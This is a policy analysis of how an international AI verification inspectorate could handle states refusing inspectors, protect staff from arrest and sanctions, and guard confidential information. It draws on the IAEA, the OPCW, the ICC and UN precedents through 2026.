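The Additional Protocol has the better default for new inspectors but is slow. A state that uses all its time can keep a new inspector out for more than four months: a week for the notice to arrive by post, three months to decide and a month to issue the visa. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the deadlines for objections and visas run at the same time, so a new inspector could be ready to travel about a month after the state acknowledges the list.

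None of these designation rules excludes a nationality from routine inspections, so a state that objects to one must use its right of refusal. The rules are stricter for challenge inspections, which one state requests because it suspects another. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex bars citizens of either state from the team and requires its members to come from a separately designated list. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, also bars citizens of either state from its on-site inspection teams. In a chemical challenge inspection, the requesting state names an observer, who may stay in touch with that state's embassy throughout.

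### Why states want the right

Governments have a serious reason to want some control over who inspects their sites. Inspectors may pass information to their home governments, as happened at UNSCOM, and a state that expects an attack will not want a potential attacker's former officers inside its sites. The owner of an AI data centre could also have a commercial worry if an inspector had previously designed training runs for a rival developer.

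A simple right of refusal also avoids disputes over individual inspectors. The state does not have to prove that an inspector is a spy, which it may know only from a source it cannot reveal, and the inspector avoids a public accusation. Without this right, some governments would probably not sign a verification agreement.

Because a state does not have to explain a refusal, the right is easy to abuse. A state can remove the inspectors most likely to find something, and offer to take some of them back in exchange for a concession. It can also use refusals to gain time. If the IAEA proposes a replacement after each refusal and the state takes the full 30 days every time, three refusals take about three months. Under the Additional Protocol's longer deadline, they could take more than nine months.

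### Iran's withdrawals in 2023

On 16 September 2023, Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing the designation of several inspectors, having removed another shortly before. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Rafael Grossi (2023) said that these inspectors were among the agency's most experienced and had unique knowledge of enrichment, the process that can turn uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material. By his account, Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country.

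An AFP report carried by VOA cited a diplomatic source who said Iran had excluded eight inspectors, including French and German citizens. If those eight were a third of the core group, the group had about 24 members, though both figures are rough. Another diplomatic source, quoted in The New Arab's *IAEA slams Iran's inspector exclusion as 'unjustified'*, pointed to the inspectors' "knowledge of the locations". A replacement may already be an expert in enrichment but has to learn the locations on site.

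Iran's foreign ministry called the exclusion retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). In that explanation, the ministry did not accuse the inspectors of any wrongdoing. Iran later wrote to the agency, saying it had acted within its rights. Grossi condemned the decision as "disproportionate and unprecedented" but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

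The four governments protested three days later in the *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2023). Grossi took his complaint to the Board of Governors in November, but the Board took no action on Iran at that meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. On 5 June 2024, almost nine months after the withdrawals, the Board passed a resolution calling on Iran to reverse them (IAEA, 2024), but it did not bring the inspectors back.

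In November 2024, Grossi told the Board that Iran had agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, which he welcomed (IAEA, 2024). In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2024), their statement to the same Board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany noted that Iran had still not reversed its decision to remove inspectors. If AFP's figure is right, Iran had removed eight and was now offering only to consider accepting four. A government that can remove inspectors without giving anything up can later present accepting a few as a concession.

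Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. TRT World's *IAEA removes inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on* reports that the agency withdrew its last inspectors soon afterwards, amid worries about their safety. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*, Iran has since declined talks on resuming inspections and has recently let inspectors visit only the Bushehr power plant. The 2023 refusals did not cause this breakdown, and outsiders cannot easily tell what the loss of its best enrichment inspectors caused the agency to miss before the war.

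### Four refusals out of 120

Suppose an AI inspectorate has 120 inspectors, of whom 12 can examine training records, the logs that show how a developer used its chips to build a model. If a state refuses four of those 12, it keeps out a third of the people who could recognise a forbidden training run. Yet it has refused only 3 per cent of all the inspectors, so its ambassador can truthfully tell the governing council that it has accepted nearly everyone.

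The loss matters more because specialists also have other work. If each is free for a new inspection a quarter of the time, the body has three people available on an average day with 12 specialists, and two with eight. With eight, an inspection that needs two people has nobody in reserve, and one illness postpones it.

A limit on total refusals would not prevent this. A cap of 5 per cent would let the state refuse six people, who could be half the specialists. A total cap would protect nine of the 12 only if the founders set it at 2.5 per cent, or three people, which may be too few for a government with real worries about some of the other 108. Two limits would work better, for example 10 per cent of the pool and a quarter of the people with any listed skill. The four refusals would then be within the overall limit of 12 but exceed the limit of three for training records.

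The skill limit should count everyone the state currently bars. A limit of three refusals a year would let a government remove all 12 specialists in four years. The list of skills should include experience of the state's own sites, since Iran's refusals removed that too. The council should approve the list before the body proposes any names. Otherwise the head of the body could define skills so narrowly that a quarter of each group was less than one person, and the state could refuse nobody.

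Nationality rules can undermine the skill limit. Suppose five of the 12 specialists are American, four are Chinese and three come from elsewhere. If the United States requests a challenge inspection in China, the usual exclusion of both countries' nationals leaves only those three. China could already have refused all of them without exceeding its limit of a quarter of the 12. The body should therefore recalculate the limit for challenge inspections, counting only the specialists the nationality rule allows. Even if China refuses none, three are too few, which is another reason to train specialists from other countries early.

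A data centre abroad creates a similar problem. When one state's facility stands on another's territory, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to be designated for both states. If this rule applied to a government's data centre in a friendly country, the owner could refuse three specialists and the host three others, leaving six of the twelve. The two governments should share a single limit on refusals for that site.

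### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to treat an inspector as accepted unless the state objects by a deadline. An AI inspectorate should combine this default with the 30-day limit used for chemical inspectors and the Additional Protocol's rule fixing the date on which a notice counts as received. A small foreign ministry may overlook a name it would have refused, but it can still object later. The default would not have helped against Iran, which removed inspectors it had already accepted.

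A cap would have helped more, because refusals beyond it would break the agreement. Grossi had to concede that Iran was exercising a right. A state could still stop an inspector at the airport after reaching its cap, but it could not claim to be acting lawfully. However, governments may treat the cap as an allowance and use all of it, so the body would need a larger pool of inspectors. A government with sound evidence against more inspectors than the cap covers could show it to the head of the body. The head could then end those designations without counting them against the cap, much as the IAEA's Director General may withdraw an inspector on his own initiative.

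Requiring a state to give reasons for refusing an inspector makes some abuses harder. The agreement could accept grounds such as hidden intelligence work, a recent job with a competitor or a past breach of confidentiality, but not anger at the inspector's government. However, a state can invent a reason, and an untested accusation could damage an inspector's career. The state should therefore give its reasons in confidence to the head of the verification body, and the council should see only how often each state uses each ground.

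A ban on refusals after notice stops a state from changing the team when it most wants to. It also forces a government to admit an inspector even if it has new evidence against her. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives that government some protection by letting it escort the team and raise suspected abuses of immunity with the Director-General. In a challenge inspection, it may also, in exceptional cases, allow only individual inspectors into certain areas. An AI inspectorate could use the same method to keep an inspector under suspicion out of the most sensitive room without cancelling the visit. The 30-day delay before other objections take effect is also worth copying, because a state that expects an inspection could otherwise object the day before the notice arrives.

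Under the existing rules, the head of the agency has to decide whether refusals are serious enough to refer to the council. The IAEA's model agreement provides for referral by the Director General when a state repeatedly refuses inspectors and this would impede inspections. The OPCW's Director-General must refer the matter once he believes refusals are harming the work, but reaching that conclusion means confronting a member state. An automatic report whenever a state exceeds either limit would remove the need for that decision. The report should cover withdrawals as well as refusals of new names, because the referral clauses in both texts are written in terms of a state's failure to accept inspectors.

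A report alone may achieve little. If the council receives it and does nothing, as the IAEA's Board did in November 2023, other governments learn that they can refuse inspectors without consequence. The founders could instead provide that refusals beyond the cap lapse unless the council votes to uphold them. On a council with the OPCW's 41 members and two-thirds rule, 14 members could then keep an inspector on the list, whereas the same number could block her return if the council had to vote to restore her. Governments that fear a hostile minority on the council would resist this and may accept it only with a higher cap.

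A state can get around all these rules by accepting an inspector and then never processing her visa application. The IAEA's standard agreement requires only that the state issue a visa "as quickly as possible". Even when visas are issued promptly, single-trip visas are a problem because each application warns the state that an inspector is coming. The Additional Protocol allows some visits at two hours' notice, which would be impossible if the inspector first had to apply for a visa.

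Multiple-entry visas solve this, and both the Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention require them. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires states to issue them within 48 hours of an application. Border authorities then lose a regular chance to re-examine people whose jobs and loyalties may change, but the state can still object to a designated inspector at any time. An AI inspectorate should ask for visas that are valid for at least two years and issued within the 30 days the state has to reply to the list. It should count anyone still without a visa after that as refused, so that the delay counts against the state's allowance.

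## Protecting staff from arrest, sanctions and threats

A government that has accepted an inspector and given her a visa can still arrest her, and other governments can also act against her. The states that matter most are the one under inspection, the one that hosts the body's headquarters, the inspector's own state, and any other state that controls the banks or software she depends on.

| Who can hurt her | How | Legal protection | Where it is weak |
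|---|---|---|---|
| The inspected state | Arrest, a spying charge, threats | Immunities in the inspection agreement | The state holds the inspector, and the body can only protest |
| The host state | Lawsuits, police searches, refusal of visas or residence permits | A headquarters agreement between the host and the body | The body cannot easily move |
| Her own state | Arrest on a home visit, loss of her passport, pressure on relatives | The same immunities, unless the state has excluded its citizens | Her family, home and savings are often there |
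| A third state that controls banking or software | Frozen accounts, cancelled services, entry bans | Often none | Companies elsewhere comply too, for fear of losing business in that state |

### What immunity covers

Most of the legal protection is functional immunity, which shields a person from a state's courts and police for acts done in an official capacity. The model is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. Under Section 18, UN officials are immune from legal process for what they say, write or do in their jobs. Section 22 covers experts on mission, who work for the UN but are not on its staff. They have the same immunity for official acts, and police may not arrest them or seize their baggage during a mission. Section 18 gives ordinary officials no such protection from arrest, so police who detain one can claim to be investigating a private matter.

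The IAEA's 1959 privileges agreement gives inspectors the protections of both officials and experts during an inspection and on the way there and back. The standard safeguards agreement requires a state to apply these rules even if it never joined the privileges agreement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex gives inspectors most of a diplomat's immunities from the time they arrive in a country until they leave. Local police may not arrest them, enter their rooms or open their papers, and criminal courts may not try them, even for private acts. After they leave, they keep immunity only for their official acts.

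The difference between functional and diplomatic immunity would matter if a state accused an inspector of spying. Under functional immunity, a court has to decide whether copying a certain file was part of her job, and she may be jailed while it does. Under diplomatic immunity, the court does not have to decide this while she is in the country. An AI inspectorate should give its inspectors the diplomatic immunity that chemical weapons inspectors have, even if the state insists on narrower protection for the equipment they take out with them.

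### Who decides whether an act was official

As a UN special rapporteur, the Malaysian lawyer Param Cumaraswamy was an independent expert who reported to the UN on the independence of judges. In a 1995 magazine interview, he criticised the handling of some Malaysian lawsuits, and companies sued him in Malaysia for defamation. The UN Secretary-General certified that he had spoken in the course of his mission, but the Malaysian courts did not treat this as conclusive.

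In *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), the International Court of Justice held by fourteen votes to one that the rapporteur, Cumaraswamy, was immune from legal process for what he said in an interview. The Court reasoned that the UN Secretary-General has the main responsibility for deciding whether an act was part of a mission. National courts must presume that his finding is correct and may depart from it only for "the most compelling reasons". They must also settle immunity at the start of a case, since a person who wins it after a full trial has already suffered most of the harm. The Court added that Cumaraswamy should not have to pay any costs the Malaysian courts had imposed on him.

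Immunity belongs to the organisation, so an inspector cannot waive it, even by signing a statement in custody. Under the 1946 Convention, the Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The Director-General of the OPCW has a similar power over inspectors' immunity, and any waiver must be express. A state that wants to put an inspector on trial will therefore press the head of the body for a waiver. Drafters should require the head to hear the inspector before deciding and to give written reasons for any waiver.

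### Why a person's own nationality is the weak point

Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, was writing a report on human rights and youth for a UN sub-commission when his government stopped him from travelling to present it. Romania told the UN that he was ill, and argued that the 1946 Convention did not protect an expert in his own country. The International Court of Justice unanimously rejected that argument in an advisory opinion of 15 December 1989. It held that experts have the Convention's immunities at home as well as abroad, whether or not they travel, unless their state excluded its own citizens through a valid reservation when it joined. Romania's government fell a week later, so whether it would have complied is unknown.

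Some states have treaty reservations that limit the legal protections their own citizens receive as staff. The American reservation covers only income tax and military service. A new agreement should forbid all such reservations. Otherwise, a state could join and still keep the power to prosecute any of its citizens who worked for the inspectorate.

Even without a reservation, a staff member arrested by their own state has no government to protest on their behalf, as a foreigner would. Argentina protested Iran's threats against Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Argentine head, according to La Unión's *Argentina repudió las amenazas de Irán contra Rafael Grossi*. The organisation can bring a claim itself, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1949, but it has no embassy, no trade to withhold and no prisoners to exchange.

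A state can also avoid immunity by charging its citizen with something unrelated to the international job. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister, was president of the police organisation Interpol when he disappeared on a trip to China in September 2018. Beijing announced that he was under investigation for bribery, Interpol received his resignation, and in 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison. The charges may have been true. Either way, functional immunity does not cover taking bribes in a government post, so Interpol had no legal ground to object.

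### The detentions in Yemen

The Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital, seized 13 UN staff in a wave of raids in June 2024, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026). The New Arab's *UN accused of failing to protect Yemeni staff* reports that, after more arrests, they held 70 current and five former UN employees by early November 2026. Two detainees had recently been freed, one of whom needed specialised medical care.

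Two UN employees have died in Houthi custody. Ahmed Ba'alawi of the World Food Programme died in February 2025, 18 days after his arrest. The family of Mohammad al-Shami, a Yemeni who worked for the UN human rights office, learned of his death in late October 2026 after more than two years without contact. Relatives said he had died about a month earlier, but Arab News' *How Houthi detentions are choking Yemen's humanitarian lifeline* reports that he had been dead for a year and a half. The UN could not tell which was right because it had never had access to him.

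The Houthis accuse the detainees of belonging to foreign spy networks. Maysaa Shuja'aldeen of the Sanaa Center, a Yemeni research institute, told Arab News that some leaders sincerely believe aid workers are spies, and that captors have found ordinary emails on confiscated laptops. If she is right, better legal drafting would not have helped, because captors who mistake routine emails for evidence of spying will also see immunity as a cover for it.

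Human Rights Watch counted at least six detainees whom Houthi authorities had sent to a special prosecutor on 23 August, including a UN employee and a UN consultant (*Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen*, 2026). It later counted eight people facing spying charges that can carry the death penalty, according to Patrika's *यमन में हूतियों की कैद में 77 UN कर्मचारी* (2026). The Houthis also broadcast a video of a detained employee making what a UN spokesman called a "visibly forced statement". The spokesman said that the UN had appealed to the Security Council and to influential governments, but "we haven't received the results we needed", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN condemns broadcast of coerced statement* (2026).

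The Houthis' arrests of UN staff in Yemen are relevant to an inspectorate because any international body hires local drivers, translators and engineers. These staff live in the country and can't leave as easily as a foreign inspector when arrests begin. The New Arab reports criticism that the UN protects its Yemeni staff less well than its foreign staff. The comparison is limited because the people arrested were not inspectors, and the Houthis are not a recognised government that could lose a seat in an international body.

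### Threats and bombs in Iran

During the June 2025 war, the hardline Iranian newspaper *Kayhan* called for Grossi's execution as an Israeli spy. The IAEA's remaining inspectors left Iran on 4 July. Infobae's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 Mohammad Reza Naghdi, an adviser to the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, called Grossi an Israeli and said he would get "what he deserves", without specifying what that would be.

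Iran complains that the IAEA's reports help Iran's enemies justify attacks. Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, accused Grossi of turning technical reporting into a link in a chain that leads to war. He spoke two days after the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The complaint does not excuse a threat against a named official. But an accurate adverse finding can still be useful to a government that wants to bomb the site, so inspectors in a dangerous dispute should expect the accusation however carefully they work.

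Iran also says that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Press TV's *IAEA inspectors cannot return to Iran amid US threats* (2026) reports a similar argument from Russia's envoy. The argument suits a government with something to hide, but the danger is real. Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the 2025 strikes began, and had to cancel. The immunities an inspected state grants do not bind other states that might attack it. Founders could add a promise by every member not to attack a site while inspectors are there or on their way. A government planning a surprise attack might break that promise, since warning the inspectors would reveal the plan.

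### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Its staff reach conclusions that powerful governments resent, although it does not carry out inspections. The court has issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and a former defence minister, and has looked into the conduct of American forces in Afghanistan.

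The American case against the court rests on consent. In his executive order of 6 February 2025, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court*, Trump stated that the court has no jurisdiction over the United States or Israel because neither has joined it, and that its actions expose American soldiers to harassment and possible arrest. The court's founding treaty, however, also covers crimes that citizens of non-member states commit on a member's territory. In *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marc Weller traces the American objection to an old principle that no state has to accept an international body's judgment of its conduct unless it has consented. But he argues that states may already try foreigners for atrocities and can assign that power to a court.

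An AI inspectorate would be in a stronger position if it inspected only states that had agreed to inspection. But a state's consent has not always protected UN experts. The United States joined the 1946 Convention in 1970 and has still sanctioned a UN special rapporteur, who holds the same kind of post as Cumaraswamy did. A government can argue that freezing an expert's account is not "legal process", because nobody has taken the expert to court.

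Under the order, the United States freezes any property that listed foreigners hold within US jurisdiction and forbids Americans to provide them with money, goods or services. Listed people and their spouses and children may not enter the country. The Secretary of State can extend the entry ban to any foreign employee of the court, and the government does not have to warn anyone first.

By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned 17 "persons", a term that includes organisations, according to a State Department text in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026). AP's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* counts 13 current or former court staff. The other four appear to be the special rapporteur and three Palestinian human rights groups. AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026)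 reports that the sanctions on court staff began with the prosecutor, Karim Khan, and by August 2026 included the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a Senegalese trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye. Seye's listing shows that staff who are neither judges nor elected officials can also be sanctioned.

Sanctions disrupt the daily lives of the people they target. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) reports that a Canadian judge, Kimberly Prost, lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada, and then access to Amazon and Google services. The French judge Nicolas Guillou cannot use Visa or Mastercard cards or place online orders that pass through an American company. Khan said he had lost his Microsoft work email account, but Microsoft denied this.

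On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. It also issued a licence that permits salaries, rent, insurance and members' contributions until 7 April 2027, according to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026). The State Department said the six months would give the court's members time to address American concerns, and that it could adjust the licence according to their progress. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this an ultimatum. The pressure began with individual staff and is now meant to change what the court may investigate. It seems to be having some effect. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that diplomats have discussed ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state, and that seven countries have announced their withdrawal in the past year.

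The court's registrar told its members in December that some banks now refuse even legal payments involving the court because they consider the risk too high, according to ABC Color's *La CPI pide una "solución bancaria soberana" ante rechazo por bancos* (2026). The court had received more than 95 per cent of its contributions for the year but had trouble moving the money.

### What helps when the law fails

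Evacuation protects foreign inspectors immediately, but it also gives a state that wants them gone what it wanted. Grossi says the IAEA can no longer tell where Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is. The head of the verification body should be able to order an evacuation without asking the governing council. The agreement should then treat the site as closed to inspection, so that the state cannot count the inspectors' absence as a period without adverse findings. If the danger comes from another state's bombs, the body should say so in its report and not blame the inspected state for the resulting loss of access.

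Guarantees of pay and legal defence probably matter more than more dramatic measures to someone deciding whether to sign a report. The body should continue a detained inspector's salary, extend any contract that would lapse while she is in custody, and pay her lawyers. It should do the same for former staff charged over their old jobs, since the Houthis hold five former UN employees. It should also fund challenges to sanctions in foreign courts, because few inspectors could afford them. Three ICC judges are suing the American government over their sanctions listings, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

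A reserve makes these promises credible. Covering six months' pay for 200 inspectors who each earn $130,000 a year would take $13 million. The ICC has used a cruder version, paying employees months in advance (Reuters, *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions, FT reports*, 2026). Advance pay covers a missed payroll but does not help an employee whose own bank has closed her account.

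The host state should grant residence to a staff member's whole family before any trouble starts, and let them stay for several years after the job ends, because someone whose spouse and children live near headquarters is harder to threaten than someone whose family stayed at home. Parents and siblings will usually remain where they can still be threatened. Locally hired staff need the same pay guarantees as foreign staff and an offer of relocation. The verification body should not give a local translator work so sensitive that the authorities could plausibly call it spying.

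The ICC's preparations show how difficult it is to stop relying on one state's services. The court replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German product, and found substitutes for some insurance and banking services. But suppliers outside the United States can fear American sanctions just as much. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). Software the court can run on its own machines is safer than a contract with a friendly company because it doesn't depend on a supplier's daily service.

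Payments are harder, since a body cannot run a bank by itself. Diplomats have discussed having the European Central Bank handle the court's money. A central bank has no shareholders to worry about and is a much more awkward target for sanctions than a commercial lender, but staff would still need ordinary banks to pay their rent. The European Union could also use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). The statute has a poor record. When the EU applied it to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more.

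Automatic consequences would address the weakness exposed in Yemen, that the UN has to ask governments for help one at a time. A state would trigger them by refusing the body access to a detained inspector for 48 hours, or by continuing to hold her after the body's head had certified that she was detained for an official act. An arrest alone should not be enough, because inspectors can commit real crimes, such as drunk driving, and a state should be able to stop them. Once the consequences were triggered, the state would lose its vote on the governing council and its right to refuse new inspectors. If the agreement also controlled chip imports, deliveries to the state would stop until it released the inspector.

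These penalties are mainly useful against governments that might detain a staff member for leverage and would release her if the penalties outweighed that leverage. A state that believes it has caught a spy may accept all of them. They would have no effect on an armed group outside the agreement, and a chip embargo would not hurt a state that makes its own chips.

### Inspectors who check AI

If Washington sanctioned an AI inspectorate under an order like the ICC one, the inspectorate's American specialists would need a licence to keep doing their jobs and could face penalties for working without one. The ICC order allows the government to freeze only foreigners' assets, so the government could not list an American. But the order also forbids Americans to provide services to anyone who has been listed.

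A Chinese inspector would face a different risk, because Beijing could detain her on a visit home, as it did Meng, on a charge unrelated to data centres. The body should not send people to inspect their own state or let them sign findings about it. This would remove the most obvious reason to single out an inspector, though her government may still punish her for what her colleagues wrote. Publishing findings in the body's name, without the inspectors' names, would also help a little, but the inspected state would still know who came because it accepted them.

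The United States and China also have reason to resist strong international bodies. The scholar Benjamin Thorne, interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson 2026), suggests that Washington may see the ICC as an "institutional pilot". According to Human Rights Watch, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared at a summit in November 2026 that the court and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction". An inspectorate that both the United States and China had joined would start with more goodwill in Washington than the ICC ever had, but it could lose that goodwill with its first adverse finding.

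The inspectorate would depend on these companies most for computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews. If the inspectorate re-ran logged training jobs on rented machines, it would probably rent them from a company it inspected. That company could cut off the service, and might be able to see which jobs the inspectors had chosen to check. Replacing office software, as the ICC did, is much easier than replacing thousands of AI chips.

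The body should therefore own the machines it uses for verification and run them on software it can maintain itself. It should keep a second set in another country, with enough spare parts for perhaps two years. The United States and its allies would still largely control the chip supply chain, so the body would have to buy its chips before any dispute began. It could use rented cloud services for public documents and travel bookings, provided it could switch suppliers within a few days.

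The most useful protection would be for each member to pass a law, before the agreement takes effect, that exempts the inspectorate, its staff and its suppliers from national sanctions. The American licences for the ICC show that a government can write such exemptions quickly, but a licence is not enough because the official who issued it can withdraw it. A legislature could also repeal a law, but it would normally have to do so in public, and a bank's lawyers could rely on the law until then. Disputes over the law should go to a tribunal whose jurisdiction members accept when they join. Under the 1946 Convention, an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice settles disputes between the UN and a member, but states can opt out of that clause, and China has done so.

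## Guarding what inspectors learn

An inspectorate that owns its computers still has to guard the information on them. Staff can leak secrets and outsiders can steal them, and the two risks need different defences. An oath of secrecy does not stop a hacker, and an inspector can still describe a new chip layout to an old colleague even if the files are encrypted.

An intelligence service that cannot break into a network may recruit someone who has the password. The two methods look much the same to the inspected state, because in both cases a secret that inspectors had seen has turned up abroad.

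### What the treaties require

The ban on disclosing confidential information in Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute covers even guards, who may read few documents but know who comes and goes. The 1975 staff regulations more specifically bar IAEA employees from giving unpublished information to "any person or government" unless their duties require it or the Director General authorises it. An inspector who tells her own embassy about a visit therefore breaks the rules, even if the embassy gave her no instructions.

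*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI, states that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks but cites no source. Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute contains no penalty. A court could try a former inspector only under some country's criminal law, and the agency might have to waive her immunity first.

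The OPCW has a longer set of rules, because chemical inspectors visit ordinary factories whose owners have competitors. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires inspectors to take as little confidential information as possible away from a site, and staff see it only if they need it for their work. The OPCW (1997) policy on confidentiality classifies information as restricted, protected or highly protected. The annex also requires a written description of what the holder of each secretariat post may see. During an inspection, a state may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the visit, although the annex still requires it to demonstrate compliance.

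Need-to-know rules work well for an inspector who visits one site at a time but badly for analysts who look for patterns across sites. An intelligence service would gain most from recruiting whoever adds up the unverified chip-hours from every data centre. The body could reduce the risk by giving its analysts only the totals from each site and keeping the underlying logs elsewhere.

The OPCW's ban on disclosure by former staff has no end date, but the secrecy agreement each employee signs covers only their employment and the five years after it (OPCW, 2015). Five years is probably longer than most AI models stay near the frontier, but it could be too short to protect information about a weakness in a data centre's security, which an attacker can use until someone fixes it.

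The OPCW also has a Confidentiality Commission, which answers to the conference of member states and settles disputes over breaches of confidentiality. A government that believes inspectors leaked its secrets can take its complaint there. It cannot expect compensation, though, because the annex exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff. A developer that had lost a model worth a billion dollars would care about that clause more than any other. No inspectorate could pay such a sum from its own budget, but its members could agree in advance on a compensation fund with a fixed ceiling.

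Governments that receive information from the OPCW must also protect it according to its classification. This is the weakest part of the system because the Director-General can discipline employees but not governments.

### The Russian operation in The Hague

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russians beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The Dutch put them on a plane to Moscow the same day. According to the Dutch defence ministry, which described the case publicly that October, the men worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and had entered the Netherlands on diplomatic passports three days before they were stopped. They had parked a rented car at the hotel next door, with equipment in the boot for breaking into wireless networks.

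The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury, and on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. According to the Dutch, the men planned to go on to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez tests samples for the OPCW.

The Dutch published photographs of the passports and the equipment, and American prosecutors charged the four men on the day of the announcement. Russia denied the accusation, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the trip routine. The men's presence and the contents of their car are well documented, but their purpose is an inference, though a strong one. Nobody has shown publicly that they got anything from the OPCW on this visit.

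No staff rule would have stopped the eavesdroppers, because they needed nobody inside the building, only a parking space close enough to pick up its wireless signals. The Dutch caught them, not the OPCW, which means the organisation's secrets depended on the skill and goodwill of its host. A host government that can detect eavesdropping outside the building is also well placed to eavesdrop itself. An AI inspectorate could keep wireless equipment out of its headquarters, leave open ground around it, and pay an outside team from several countries to try to break in each year.

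Travelling staff are easier targets than a headquarters. American prosecutors accuse members of the same group of hacking a Canadian anti-doping official's laptop through a hotel's wireless network in Lausanne in 2016. An inspector's computer should therefore be empty on both the outward and return journeys.

### Iran's complaints

Iran accuses the IAEA of several things, and the evidence for them varies. The oldest complaint is that confidential information becomes public. In October 2021 the state news agency IRNA (2021) carried a protest by Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who cited Article VII.F. News agencies do often quote the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran within hours of their circulation. But the IAEA sends those reports to its member states, so any of dozens of delegations could be the source.

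In June 2025, shortly before Israel attacked, Iranian state media made a more serious charge. They said that documents taken from Israel showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, whom Israel later killed. No independent expert is known to have authenticated those documents. Israel could also have learned some of the names elsewhere. A 2007 Security Council sanctions list included Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who died in an ambush in 2020, and Fereydoun Abbasi, who died in the Israeli strikes of June 2025. After the war, Mahmoud Nabavian, an Iranian member of parliament, claimed that Iran had found spying chips in inspectors' shoes but produced no public evidence.

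Iranian officials also say that the agency's work served the attackers. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. This timing does not show that anyone used inspection data to choose targets. The enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow had been public knowledge for well over a decade. Grossi replied that an attack is a political decision and that an agency report could hardly be the basis for one. In 2026 Iran's foreign ministry complained that such reports lead to war. That complaint is about how governments use the reports, so better confidentiality rules would not resolve it.

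The IAEA, for its part, stated in a May 2025 report that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi said this had happened some years earlier. The agency has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the claim. But an inspected state has a reason to want the inspectors' files, since it could learn from them what the inspectors suspect and which questions to prepare for.

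The agency cannot easily prove that it did not leak information. A record of who opened each file, and when, would help a great deal, as long as staff with access to the files could not alter it. A panel like the OPCW's commission could examine the record in private. If a developer's AI model appeared abroad a month after an inspection, the thief might well be one of the developer's own employees, and the record could clear the inspectors.

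### What changes when the secret is a model

Nuclear inspectors weigh and count uranium because theft reduces the amount left. Counting can't reveal the theft of AI model weights, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays. The verification body has to prevent copying or detect it as it happens.

An AI model's size does little to protect it from theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A 10-gigabit connection could transfer it in about 13 minutes. At one megabit a second, the transfer would take about three months, which would give someone time to notice. An inspectorate could probably accept that limit on its most sensitive network, but a company with millions of users could not.

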